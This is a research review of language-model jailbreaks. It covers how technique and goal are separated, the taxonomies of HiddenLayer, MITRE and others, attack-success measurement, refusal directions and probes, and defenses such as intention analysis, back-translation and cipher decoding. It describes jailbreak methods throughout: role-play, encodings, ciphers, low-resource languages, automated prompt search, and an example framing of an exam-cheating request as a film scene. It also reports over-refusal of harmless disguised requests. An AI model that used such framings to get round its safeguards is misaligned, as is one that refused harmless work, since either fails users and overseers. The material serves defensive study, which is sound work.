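# Technique and goal in jailbreaks: whether the two can be separated, and which of them defenses generalize over

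## What technique and goal mean in a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all decline a plain request for a bomb recipe, and people have looked for wordings that get an answer anyway since the first of these chatbots came out. Such a prompt usually has two parts that a reader can tell apart, a goal and a technique. The goal is the harmful thing the person wants, and the technique is the method of getting the request past the refusal, such as role-play, encoding or persuasion.

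Researchers use the split between technique and goal to sort attacks and to build defenses, but they disagree about how far they can rely on it.

### Refusals, guards and how to score them

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Training it to decline is called refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional version, which OpenAI used for its o3 model, as a binary choice in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe.

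Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of an attack on this training. An attacker takes a prompt P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P, so instructions for a bath bomb would not count if P asked about bombs. Some techniques work for only one request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reserve the term "universal jailbreak" for a technique that serves many goals, meaning that it works on most of the target questions in a domain such as chemical weapons.

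Real jailbreak prompts tend to combine several techniques. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports some 5,700 distinct tactics in about 17,000 jailbreak prompts from logs of ordinary chatbot use, with about six tactics per prompt.

Developers also add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these guards, sorts them by whether they check the prompt before the model sees it, the model's internal state, or the finished response. An attacker then has to get the exchange past the guard and also get the model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues built a guard at Anthropic that reads the response together with the prompt, because an answer in code words can look harmless without the question.

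The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as having obtained the harmful help. The grader may be a person, a search for stock phrases like "I'm sorry", or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are between unlike measurements. Papers differ in their goals, their graders, and how they add up repeated tries. The last difference alone can outweigh the others. If a technique works one time in ten on a given model, a paper that tries it once per goal reports 10%, while a paper that tries it twenty times per goal and counts any hit as a success reports about 88%, assuming the tries are independent. A gap between two rates is therefore much better evidence when both come from a single study with the same goals and grader than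 when they come from different papers.

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, declining a harmless request. *aiXamine* (2025), a model safety test suite, tests for it with prompts that use the word "kill" about a computer process and with harmless requests inside a story or role-play. The equivalent measure for a guard is the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries it blocks. Anthropic's earlier guard refused only 0.38% of real traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues say this limited its use in practice. Their newer guard flags 0.05%.

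### Directions and probes

Some of the evidence on technique and goal comes from inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in this space along which some property increases.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, find a refusal direction by subtraction. They run a model on 128 harmful instructions and average the activations to get μ, then do the same with 128 harmless instructions to get ν. The difference, r = μ − ν, is the direction from typical harmless to typical harmful instructions, and it controlled whether the model refused in 13 open models of that time. But in later work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports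 a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the one for refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal. Subtraction picks up whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, so what a direction means depends heavily on which prompts were used.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation by a learned list of weights, averages the results over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth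 of the cost, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini. The paper also reports that probes can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and jailbreaks are among the cases it does not fully solve.

### A goal inside a framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, who built a jailbreak detector on the idea, write the two-part description as an equation:

X = S(G, F)

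X is the prompt, G is the goal (the task or information the user seeks), and F is the framing, or how the prompt presents that goal. S is whatever process combines G and F into text. Only X is visible, so anyone studying the prompt has to infer G and F. Framing is narrower than technique because it covers only ways of presenting a readable request, such as stories, role-play and persuasion, and excludes encodings and strings of gibberish. The notation can cover those too if F stands for the whole technique.

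In one example from Farzam and colleagues, the goal is a guide to cheating in online exams. A user can ask for the guide directly, which they call a "null framing". Or the user can write as a screenwriter working on a film about a student who has to pass an online exam to get into college. The student's best friend, who is good with computers, has an idea for cheating software, and the user asks for the scene in which the friend explains how to use it. Both prompts have the same goal (G) with a different framing (F).

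Farzam and colleagues borrow from research on how people form opinions to suggest why framing affects whether a model complies. Each task comes with several considerations, each with a reward r and a penalty b. The framing F sets the weights ω(F) on those considerations, and the model complies when the weighted total ω(F)·(r − b) is above some threshold U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exam guide scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for harm, and that the threshold is 0. If the user asks for it plainly, both weights are 1, the total is −2, and the model refuses. If the film script halves the weight on harm, the total is 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 and the model complies, although the guide is the same. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure the weights.

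Harmless requests can also use a jailbreak technique, so the table has four cells, for harmful and harmless requests with and without a technique. The harmless examples here also come from Farzam and colleagues.

| | Plain delivery | Disguised delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful goal** | "Give me a guide to cheating in online exams." | A film scene in which a friend explains the cheating software |
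| **Harmless goal** | "How do I stop people pirating my work?" | A film scene in which a character works out how to protect their work from piracy |

A model should refuse the requests in the top row and help with those in the bottom row. A defense that reacts only to disguise will block the film scene about piracy. If it reacts only to alarming words, it may well miss the film scene about the exam, and it will wrongly block the request to kill a computer process.

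Training data can produce the same errors. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a set of 262,000 training examples that fills all four cells. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests when trained only on the harmful cells, but 1.6% when trained on all four. The attack success rate on disguised harmful requests rose only slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%. Llama 2 is an old and small model by now, but the logic of the result doesn't depend on its size. If every disguised prompt in the training data ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse based on the disguise alone.

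### Three meanings of "intent"

Many papers say "intent" where others say "goal", and they use the word for at least three different things.

Intent can mean the content requested. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a benign prompt as one with no harmful intent, meaning that an honest answer to it would contain nothing harmful, whatever the user's motives.

Intent can also mean the user's purpose in asking. A student and an exam supervisor could both type the plain request for a cheating guide, one to cheat and the other to know what to look out for. Yuan and colleagues use the word this way when they sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. Two of their prompts ask for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other is a little blunter. OpenAI's o3 answered the engineering version in full and refused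 the blunt one. This is a contradiction if intent means content, but if it means purpose, o3 did more or less what refusal training had taught it, judging purpose from the wording because it had no other evidence.

Finally, "intent" can mean an attacker's objective against a system. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) list leaking information, producing content that breaks the system's rules, and making the system worse at its job as objectives. In one of their examples, a user persuades an English-to-Spanish translation application to produce Hindi. This harms nobody, but it counts as a jailbreak under their definition because the developer wanted Spanish. They also distinguish the attacker's objective from the outcome, since an attack meant to extract a secret prompt may only make the system give no response.

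From here on, "intent" means the content requested, the same thing as the goal, except where the text says otherwise.

### Why techniques work at all

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons jailbreaks work, one of which they call competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. If a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply leaves no natural room for a refusal, the model can't be both obedient and safe. They tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Instructions that made refusal difficult got harmful answers to a quarter of the requests. Reversed versions of the same instructions got none, so the effect came from the content of the instructions rather than their mere presence.

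The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training didn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand requests in Base64, but GPT-4 could and sometimes complied, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to them.

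Those models are now obsolete, but Wei and colleagues used them to make an argument about training in general. They said that scale alone fixes neither problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and any new ability may be one that safety training doesn't cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a mechanism that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

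That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for guards that cover a narrow subject. Cunningham and colleagues protected Claude Opus 4 with classifiers trained on weapons-related content and built from smaller models, the larger of which was Claude Haiku 4.5. Paid attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries. Experts outside that program still found universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

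The two causes have lasted better, though more as a working hypothesis than an established result. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and said their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and sets out to refine it, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization. Both causes are about the technique, and neither predicts whether a given technique will work better for exam cheating than for malware.

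### Two questions and four views

There are two obvious experiments. The first holds G fixed and changes F, to test whether a model that refuses the exam guide in one wrapping also refuses it in another. The second holds F fixed and changes G, to test whether what the model learned about film scripts applies equally to harmful and harmless scripts, and to harms absent from its training.

Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, show why describing a jailbreak takes both a technique and a goal. Claude refused all 32 harmful requests when they came as role-plays, but for each request some other technique worked. Claude also refused a harmless request put into the same role-plays, so it had apparently learned to refuse the technique regardless of the goal.

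Researchers draw four different conclusions from the two-part description. The first, which Rao and colleagues state explicitly, is that technique and goal are independent dimensions and a good taxonomy should label every attack on both. The second is that a defense should judge the underlying request rather than the technique, since the harm lies in the request. Farzam and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the framing reveals the attack and a detector based on framing should also work for goals it wasn't trained on. The fourth is that technique and goal can't be fully separated, because many goals and framings don't combine into a sensible prompt, as Farzam and colleagues acknowledge, and because changing the wording can change what the user is asking for. This is a reason to judge the model's answer instead, as OpenAI began to do with GPT-5.

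## The case for classifying technique and goal separately

A role-play prompt that gets a chatbot to write malware will often get it to write a phishing email too. If a list of known attacks has separate entries for role-play malware and role-play phishing, a developer can easily treat them as two problems and fix only one. People who classify jailbreaks on two lists, one of techniques and one of goals, want the shared weakness to appear as a single entry in the list of techniques.

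### Two studies from 2023

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and sorted them by hand into ten patterns. Nearly all the prompts involved pretending, such as role-play or an imaginary experiment. A few turned the request into another task, like translation or running a program, and some claimed the model was in a special mode without rules. The researchers wrote 40 questions separately, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Each prompt was a template with a blank for the question, so any question fitted any prompt. They ran each of the 3,120 combinations five times on GPT-3.5 Turbo and five times on GPT-4.

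The people who posted these prompts had already separated technique from goal, since they published the technique and left a blank for the next user's goal. This is good evidence for classifying the two separately. The techniques also worked across different goals. Role-play prompts succeeded on 88% of tries for questions about illegal activities, 80% for harmful content such as harassment, and 73% for the most resistant category, which included prescribing medication without a license.

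Liu and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4 with no jailbreak technique. It answered none of 25 tries about illegal activities, compared with 70% with the jailbreak prompts. But it answered all 25 about political campaigning, a use that OpenAI's policy banned but GPT-4 evidently didn't refuse. All ten jailbreak patterns also scored 100% on that category, so those scores don't show that the patterns had any effect. In a single list mixing techniques and goals, they would look like ten perfect political jailbreaks. Separate columns for technique and goal, with plain asking included as a technique, show that GPT-4 answered the political questions just as often without a jailbreak.

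Rao and colleagues, writing the same year, gave the general reason for two lists: people can reach one harm by several techniques, and can use one technique for several harms. They sort techniques by the level of language that the attacker manipulates:

- spelling and encoding
- particular words or strings
- sentence structure, such as an unfinished sentence that the model has to complete
- meaning, such as a plain order to ignore earlier instructions
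- context, which takes in role-play and persuasion

They believe these levels cover everything an attacker can do without access to the model's parameters. They don't claim this for the finer types within each level, which they took from attacks people had already tried.

Their distinction between the attacker's objective and the outcome makes a large difference to measured attack success. Human raters read 800 attack attempts on four models. OPT, an open model from Meta, departed from its assigned task in 58% of them but did what the attacker wanted in only 11%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. The reported success rate for attacks on OPT could therefore differ by a factor of five, depending on which outcome the researchers counted.

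### What later schemes put on each list

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) merged earlier lists of jailbreak techniques and adjusted the result to fit attacks they had collected themselves. The new list has seven families: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model with distracting context, encoding and obfuscation, setting the model's goals against each other, and "data poisoning", which here means corrupting the conversation with false premises or gradual escalation. The list includes no harms. They argue that many guard models work from lists of harms, and that those labels help little in a long conversation where the harmful request only becomes explicit near the end.

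The attacks came from a challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. The nine tasks served as the list of goals and ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Direct requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Success rates for the seven technique families ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning. One technique, placing the request in a harmless-looking context such as academic research, succeeded at least once on every task.

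The ranking of technique families is weak evidence about which works best, because students chose their own techniques and most conversations used several. Students succeeded 48% of the time at one task, getting past arbitrary restrictions, so any family they favored on that task would look more effective than it was. Detecting this problem requires recording the goal separately from the technique.

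Security companies have also adopted this separation. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* classifies adversarial prompts by separating what an analyst can observe from the attacker's objective, which the analyst usually has to infer from the context and from what the system did. The observable part covers prompts, techniques and "tactics" (groups of techniques that exploit the same mechanism). The analyst tags the technique first and adds an objective only when there is enough evidence. HiddenLayer's stated reason is that this "avoids brittle one-to-one mappings between method and motive".

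That argument is stronger for some attacks than for others. An order to ignore all previous instructions reveals very little about what the attacker wants, but anyone who reads a film scene about exam-cheating software to the end can identify the attacker's goal.

HiddenLayer had less success with its list of objectives. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, concedes that the original nine entries mixed intents, impacts and classes of failure with one method, evading input and output filters, which an attacker does in order to achieve something else. The June 2026 revision sorts objectives under the traditional security headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Getting a model to produce prohibited content is now one objective under integrity, with subtypes such as phishing, self-harm and offensive hacking. These subtypes are the closest the scheme comes to a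 list of jailbreak goals.

In *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection*, Saban describes the scheme of another security company, Lasso Security. It defines intent as the outcome someone wants from the model, and a technique as a change to the prompt that makes a given intent more likely to succeed. Saban calls techniques "intent-agnostic" because they can serve benign or malicious purposes. The weak point is again the list of objectives. Saban discusses two, extracting the developer's hidden instructions and jailbreaking. If jailbreaking is itself the goal, the list assigns the same goal to a request for malware and a request for a phishing email.

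MITRE, the nonprofit behind a widely used catalog of attacks on AI systems, instead classifies jailbreaking as a technique. Its single entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, covers nine common prompting strategies, automated searches for prompts, and editing the model's weights. The entry also describes what attackers want from a jailbreak and refers to other entries, such as data leakage. Readers of an incident report that cites this entry can't tell from the citation whether the attacker wrote a story or retrained the model. That may be acceptable in a catalog of whole operations, where the jailbreak is one step among many, but nearly all the variation that matters to someone testing a chatbot's refusals falls within this one entry.

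Both company schemes show that practitioners find the separation useful, and others borrow from them. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise language models, drew partly on HiddenLayer's scheme for its list of 13 techniques. But neither company's description of its scheme includes any measurement showing that the scheme catches more attacks.

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes the widest comparison, examining each category in 44 earlier classification schemes. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, but many of the schemes also cover jailbreaks. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 describe how the attack text is built. The other 709 describe something else, such as the goal, the route by which the text arrives, or the method by which the attacker found it. Some schemes were meant only to list goals,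 so these 709 categories are not necessarily mistakes. Still, most of the schemes either sort attacks by something other than how the text is built or mix several principles.

Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by construction and ignore the goal, which let them compare attacks from sources that had used incompatible labels. They labeled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in about 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition ones, or about 63% after correcting for labeling errors. A defense that does well on the benchmarks has therefore been tested on very little of what attackers use against a defended system. The evidence comes from only one competition, but classifying the same attacks by harm would not have revealed this gap.

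### Whether the list helps a judge

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a taxonomy improves detection. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 detected 60 of the attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy in its instructions and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 more attempts but missed 2 that it had detected before. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

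All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long description of attack methods may have helped GPT-5 recognize them, or it may just have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. The test set would need to include harmless conversations to tell which happened.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were about to make the assistant comply. Without the taxonomy, it found an average of 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked; with it, 26%. At the next level of detail, the figures were 14% and 20%. Since GPT-5 missed most of the families even with the taxonomy, accurate naming of techniques seems unlikely to explain the gain in detection. The result supports little more than further tests of taxonomies as instructions for a judge.

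### Ninety entries instead of two thousand

Classifying technique and goal separately takes fewer categories, whichever detector is used. Suppose there are 50 techniques and 40 goals. A list of every combination has 2,000 entries, while two separate lists have 90 in total. A new technique adds 40 entries to the combined list but only one to the separate lists.

As bookkeeping, this works however attacks behave. A developer usually wants something more ambitious, which is to test a fraction of the 2,000 combinations and predict the rest. That takes an assumption about how techniques and goals combine. A standard way to write it is:

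log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + α(t) + β(g) + γ(t, g)

Here p is the probability that technique t gets help with goal g, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The constant μ sets the overall level. The technique effect α(t) is how much the technique helps in general, and the goal effect β(g) is how easy the goal is in general. The interaction γ(t, g) is how much better or worse the technique does on this goal than those general effects predict.

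If every interaction is zero, the whole table of 2,000 combinations follows from 89 numbers: the constant, 49 technique effects and 39 goal effects, with one technique and one goal as reference points. If the interactions can take any value, they add 1,911 numbers. The model then has 2,000 unknowns, as many as there are combinations, and nobody can predict a combination without testing it. The real interactions presumably fall between these two cases, and the predictive half of the economy argument holds only to the extent that they are small.

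It is easy to see interactions that aren't there. Take an invented technique that multiplies the odds of success by 20, whatever the goal:

| | Plain request | With the technique | Gain in points | Rates multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal A** | 1% | 17% | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| **Goal B** | 10% | 69% | 59 | 7 | 20 |

The odds for goal A rise from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of about 17%, and the odds for goal B rise from 1/9 to 20/9, or about 69%. The technique looks almost four times as strong on goal B if we compare percentage-point gains, but more than twice as strong on goal A if we compare ratios of success rates. In the model it is equally strong on both, because it multiplies the odds by twenty for each goal, and the interaction is zero. Unequal gains therefore don't show an interaction by themselves. If goal B had only reached 40%, its odds would have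 risen sixfold instead of twentyfold, and that would be an interaction.

The 2023 results of Liu and colleagues have examples of both. Role-play prompts succeeded 88% of the time on illegal activities and 73% on the resistant category of unlicensed advice. Prompts disguised as computer programs succeeded 62% and 42% of the time. The odds of success fell by similar factors, 2.6 for role-play and 2.3 for the program disguise, so there was almost no interaction, even though the drops of 15 and 20 percentage points look different. Translation, however, went from 36% on unlicensed advice to 100% on illegal activities, where a factor of 2.6 would have predicted about 60%. But each translation figure rests on only 25 tries, five questions asked five times each, so the gap may reflect those few questions more than the technique. Newer benchmarks that cross many techniques with many goals offer a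 better test.

Low success rates also make a technique's effect hard to measure. GPT-4 answered none of the 25 plain requests about illegal activities, which is compatible with a true rate of zero or of about 11%. Since the jailbreak prompts succeeded 70% of the time, they may have multiplied the odds of success by 18 or by 18,000. When a model refuses nearly every plain request, researchers need a great many trials to compare a technique with plain requests, or they must compare techniques with each other.

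Separate lists of techniques and goals would still be useful even if the two interacted strongly. An interaction is a departure from the result expected from the technique and the goal, each considered alone, so a researcher has to classify them separately to find one.

### Mixed entries, stacked techniques and missing threats

Critics can point out that the taxonomists' own lists sometimes mix technique and goal. Liu and colleagues define attention shifting, one of their three types of technique, as a change in both the context and the intention of the conversation, which puts part of the goal on the technique list. HiddenLayer did the opposite and listed filter evasion, a technique, among the objectives. The usual fix is to split the entry and put each part on the right list. Damianakis and Psounis did this for the earlier schemes, marking some categories as only partly about construction.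 People can find and correct such errors by asking which list an entry belongs to, which is a fairly good argument for having two lists.

Prompts that combine several techniques are a more serious problem, because they are the normal case. A list with one label per attack needs a new entry for each combination. Rao and colleagues criticize some taxonomies for this and allow several labels per attack instead. One of their examples orders the model to forget its instructions, gives it a murderer's persona and leaves a sentence for it to finish. It gets three technique labels and two intent labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls each technique a "primitive", a combination of primitives a "composite", and a composite with all its details fixed a "variant", which is what the researchers run and score. Damianakis and Psounis attach each label to the words that carry the technique. Their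 median benchmark template has three techniques, and only 38% of templates stay within one of their six broad classes.

Labels of this kind become less reliable as they get finer. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label their records, and one of the two authors labeled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's answers. The model and the author agreed on the complete set of broad classes for 87% of records, but on the complete set of techniques for only 56%. With only one human annotator, we can't tell how much of that disagreement comes from the model's errors and how much from vague categories.

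When a prompt stacks two techniques, the simplest extension of the model adds their effects. But fifty techniques make 1,225 pairs, and each pair could have its own interaction. There is little data on these interactions. In the collection that Liu and colleagues studied, 76 of the 78 prompts involved pretending, so there is almost nothing to compare pretending with. In the Sapienza challenge, the most successful pair combined dictating how the answer should begin with mixing legitimate and harmful objectives. It worked in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%, while dictating the beginning worked 31% of the time across all its combinations. The second technique apparently added nothing, though 20 conversations are too few to be sure. If effects do roughly add up, separate lists save even more work, since a full list of pairs and goals would need 49,000 entries.

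The figure of 50 techniques also depends on how finely techniques are divided. Published lists have seven families, ten patterns or 13 techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis have 34 techniques with 131 subtypes. The lists also differ in what they include. *BELLS-O* includes pictures made of text characters as a technique, while Lu reports that HiddenLayer has removed them as a standalone entry. A broadly defined technique may also cover prompts with little in common. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped their templates automatically by similarity, templates from different benchmarks with identical technique labels landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style affected the grouping more than the shared technique did. A measured effect of "role-play" is therefore an average over particular role-plays, and a developer who relies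 on it assumes that the next one will be similar.

The last complaint, from Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), is that existing taxonomies mostly capture surface form or generation method rather than what the attacker is after. Their remedy is to add a list of cyberattack classes, which is itself a second list, so the complaint doesn't count against keeping separate lists. It is a fair criticism of the goal lists written so far. Rao and colleagues put hate speech and bomb instructions under the same heading, although a developer deciding which failures to fix first needs to know that one is much worse than the other. HiddenLayer added subtypes for prohibited content only in 2026.

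Sorting by threat alone has the reverse problem. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) groups attacks that unfold over several messages by their intent, but warns that attacks with the same intent label share an objective, not necessarily a way of operating. They differ in their mechanism, in how much of the conversation a defender has to watch, and in whether they need other models to run, so the survey adds a second table that lists the attacks by method.

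## The case for judging the underlying request

A list of techniques is never complete, because anyone can invent a new persona, code or story, but a bomb recipe is equally harmful whichever technique is used to get it. If a defense could recover the plain request from a disguised prompt, the developer would only have to decide which requests to refuse, and models already refuse most plain harmful requests. In the notation X = S(G, F), the defense infers G from X and judges G alone.

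There is some reason to think a defense can judge the underlying request, because the target model has to understand that request to answer it. An attacker who hides the goal too well gets nothing useful back. Even Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), who criticize this kind of defense in *DOUBTPROBE*, accept that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and only reorganize it. But such a defense has to recover the request and then judge it, and it can fail at either step.

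### Asking the model what the user wants

The simplest way to judge the underlying request is to ask the model to identify it. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) had a model handle each prompt in two rounds. The model first states the prompt's essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. It then answers the prompt with that intention in mind, under an instruction to follow safety policy strictly.

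They tested this on eight models of the time with up to five attacks, including role-play, nested stories, and strings of characters found by automated search. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model with little safety training, the defense lowered the average attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.85%. MPT-30B, another open model, stated the intention correctly for nearly every prompt in one set of disguised requests, so recognizing the request was evidently not its main problem. It still complied with 89.6% of those requests without the defense and about 19% with it.

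Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that complicates their explanation, replacing the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Attack success rose as more intentions were replaced, but it stayed below 10% even when none was correct. They attribute the low rate to the format of the exchange. The second-round instruction probably helps too, since it reminds the model to be safe whatever the stated intention is. So a low attack success rate doesn't prove that the model identified the underlying request.

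Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish defenses that make a model refuse everything more often from those that widen the gap in refusals between harmful and harmless requests. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text, whether it would refuse each prompt. Safety reminders raised refusal for both kinds of request, while methods that rewrite or restate the query, including intention analysis, tended to widen the gap, which is what a defender wants. But when the models wrote real answers, intention analysis hardly changed the share of harmful prompts blocked, which went from 6% to 7% for the smaller model on one test set and from 30% to 26% for the larger model on another. Part of each prompt was an image, which may limit what a restatement of the text can reveal.

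### Inferring the request from the answer

An attacker writes the prompt but doesn't write the model's answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, built a defense on this difference:

1. The target model drafts an answer. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal.
2. A second model reads only the draft and guesses what request it answers, choosing the most harmful guess if several fit.
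3. The system calculates how likely the draft would be as an answer to the guessed request. If the likelihood is too low, it ignores the guess and releases the draft.
4. Otherwise the target model receives the guessed request as a fresh prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal, and if it complies, the user gets the original draft.

The hardest test used PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Without a defense, PAIR succeeded on 92% of 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-13B. Back-translation reduced this to 6%, but the rate rose to 44% when the attacking model could try its prompts on the defended system. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding rates with back-translation were 12% and 24%. In the harder setting on Vicuna, each rival defense let at least 94% of attacks through. All these rates are on the low side, because an attack counted as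 successful only if the grader gave the answer the maximum harm rating of 10.

Wang and colleagues also had the target model rate the harm in its own draft. When the easier version of PAIR was used against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 34% of attacks succeeded against this check and 12% against back-translation. Those models were apparently better at refusing harmful requests than at rating the harm in their own answers.

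Back-translation removes a disguise only if the disguise leaves no trace in the answer. A draft reply to the exam-cheating film prompt would be a film scene, so the second model could reasonably guess that the user had asked for one, and the target model might accept that request again. The instruction to choose the most harmful guess should make this less likely, but it can also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues report a related weakness with ciphers, which the second model may not be able to read.

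### Decoding before classifying

Most guard models have no recovery step. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on 1,879 unsafe prompts, both plain and disguised with ten techniques: five ready-made templates, three encodings or translations, and two disguises as code. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, blocked 81.64% of the plain prompts and 57.48% of the disguised ones. For OpenAI's moderation service, the rate fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

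The average includes some near-total failures. Llama Guard blocked 2.55% of the prompts in Base64 and 4.84% of those in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It blocked 32.73% of those in Zulu. Yang and colleagues tested only the guards, so a prompt that got past one would not necessarily have jailbroken a model.

Yang and colleagues' defense first uses ordinary software to decode the prompt. The software tries Base64, then checks whether the language is Zulu and translates it if so, and otherwise tries every Caesar shift until the text looks like English. They then pass the result to Llama Guard, which they had also trained on 940 harmful prompts disguised with the same ten techniques.

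Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65% of the test prompts. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.23%, adding only the training raised it to 92.31%, and adding both raised it to 94.05%. The decoder therefore added less than two percentage points once the guard had been trained on examples of the techniques.

That makes *DecipherGuard* weaker support for judging the request. Every disguised prompt in the training data was labeled "unsafe", so the guard could have learned to flag the disguise, much as Llama 2 did in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Yang and colleagues measured false alarms on 2,000 plain, harmless instructions, and their combined score implies a rate of about 1.1%. They didn't test disguised harmless requests, which would have shown whether the guard was flagging the disguise. The decoder on its own is a cleaner example, because it changes what the guard reads without training it on techniques.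 But its use is narrow, since someone has to write a decoder for each encoding in advance, and no decoder can remove a role-play.

### Using the technique to find the question

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the technique as a clue to the request. Its framework first builds a database by having a language model read known jailbreak prompts, list the strategies in each, and condense them into a short summary such as "assign an amoral personality, disregard ethical rules". The paper calls this summary the "attack essence", which is a little misleading because the summary describes how the attack works and deliberately leaves out what the attacker wants.

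When a new prompt arrives, the model summarizes the prompt's strategies in the same way, and the system retrieves up to five similar attacks. A judge model then receives the prompt, the summary and the retrieved examples. Under its instructions, the judge must use the strategies to work out the user's actual question, for instance by decoding Morse code, and then judge that question regardless of the framing. It must not call a prompt harmful just because it shares strategies with known attacks.

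Xiang and colleagues tested the framework on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model with new versions of known jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods. Their harmless prompts made the test unusually demanding, because some only sounded dangerous and others used jailbreak techniques to ask for something innocent.

| Defense | Attack success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 5.71% | 2.18% |
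| Matching strategies, with no judgment of the question | 35.41% | 36.29% |
| Judging the question, with no strategy summaries | 21.55% | 22.07% |
| Intention analysis | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.40% | 8.30% |

The second row is probably the best evidence in these papers for judging the request apart from the technique. A system that blocked any prompt with a familiar strategy missed a third of the attacks and blocked a third of the harmless requests. That detector was crude because it relied on the single closest match, so a better one might do well. The false alarms from intention analysis also suggest that jailbreak templates can lead a model to judge an innocent request harmful. The third row, however, supports considering the technique, since the judge missed far more attacks and raised far more false alarms without the summaries.

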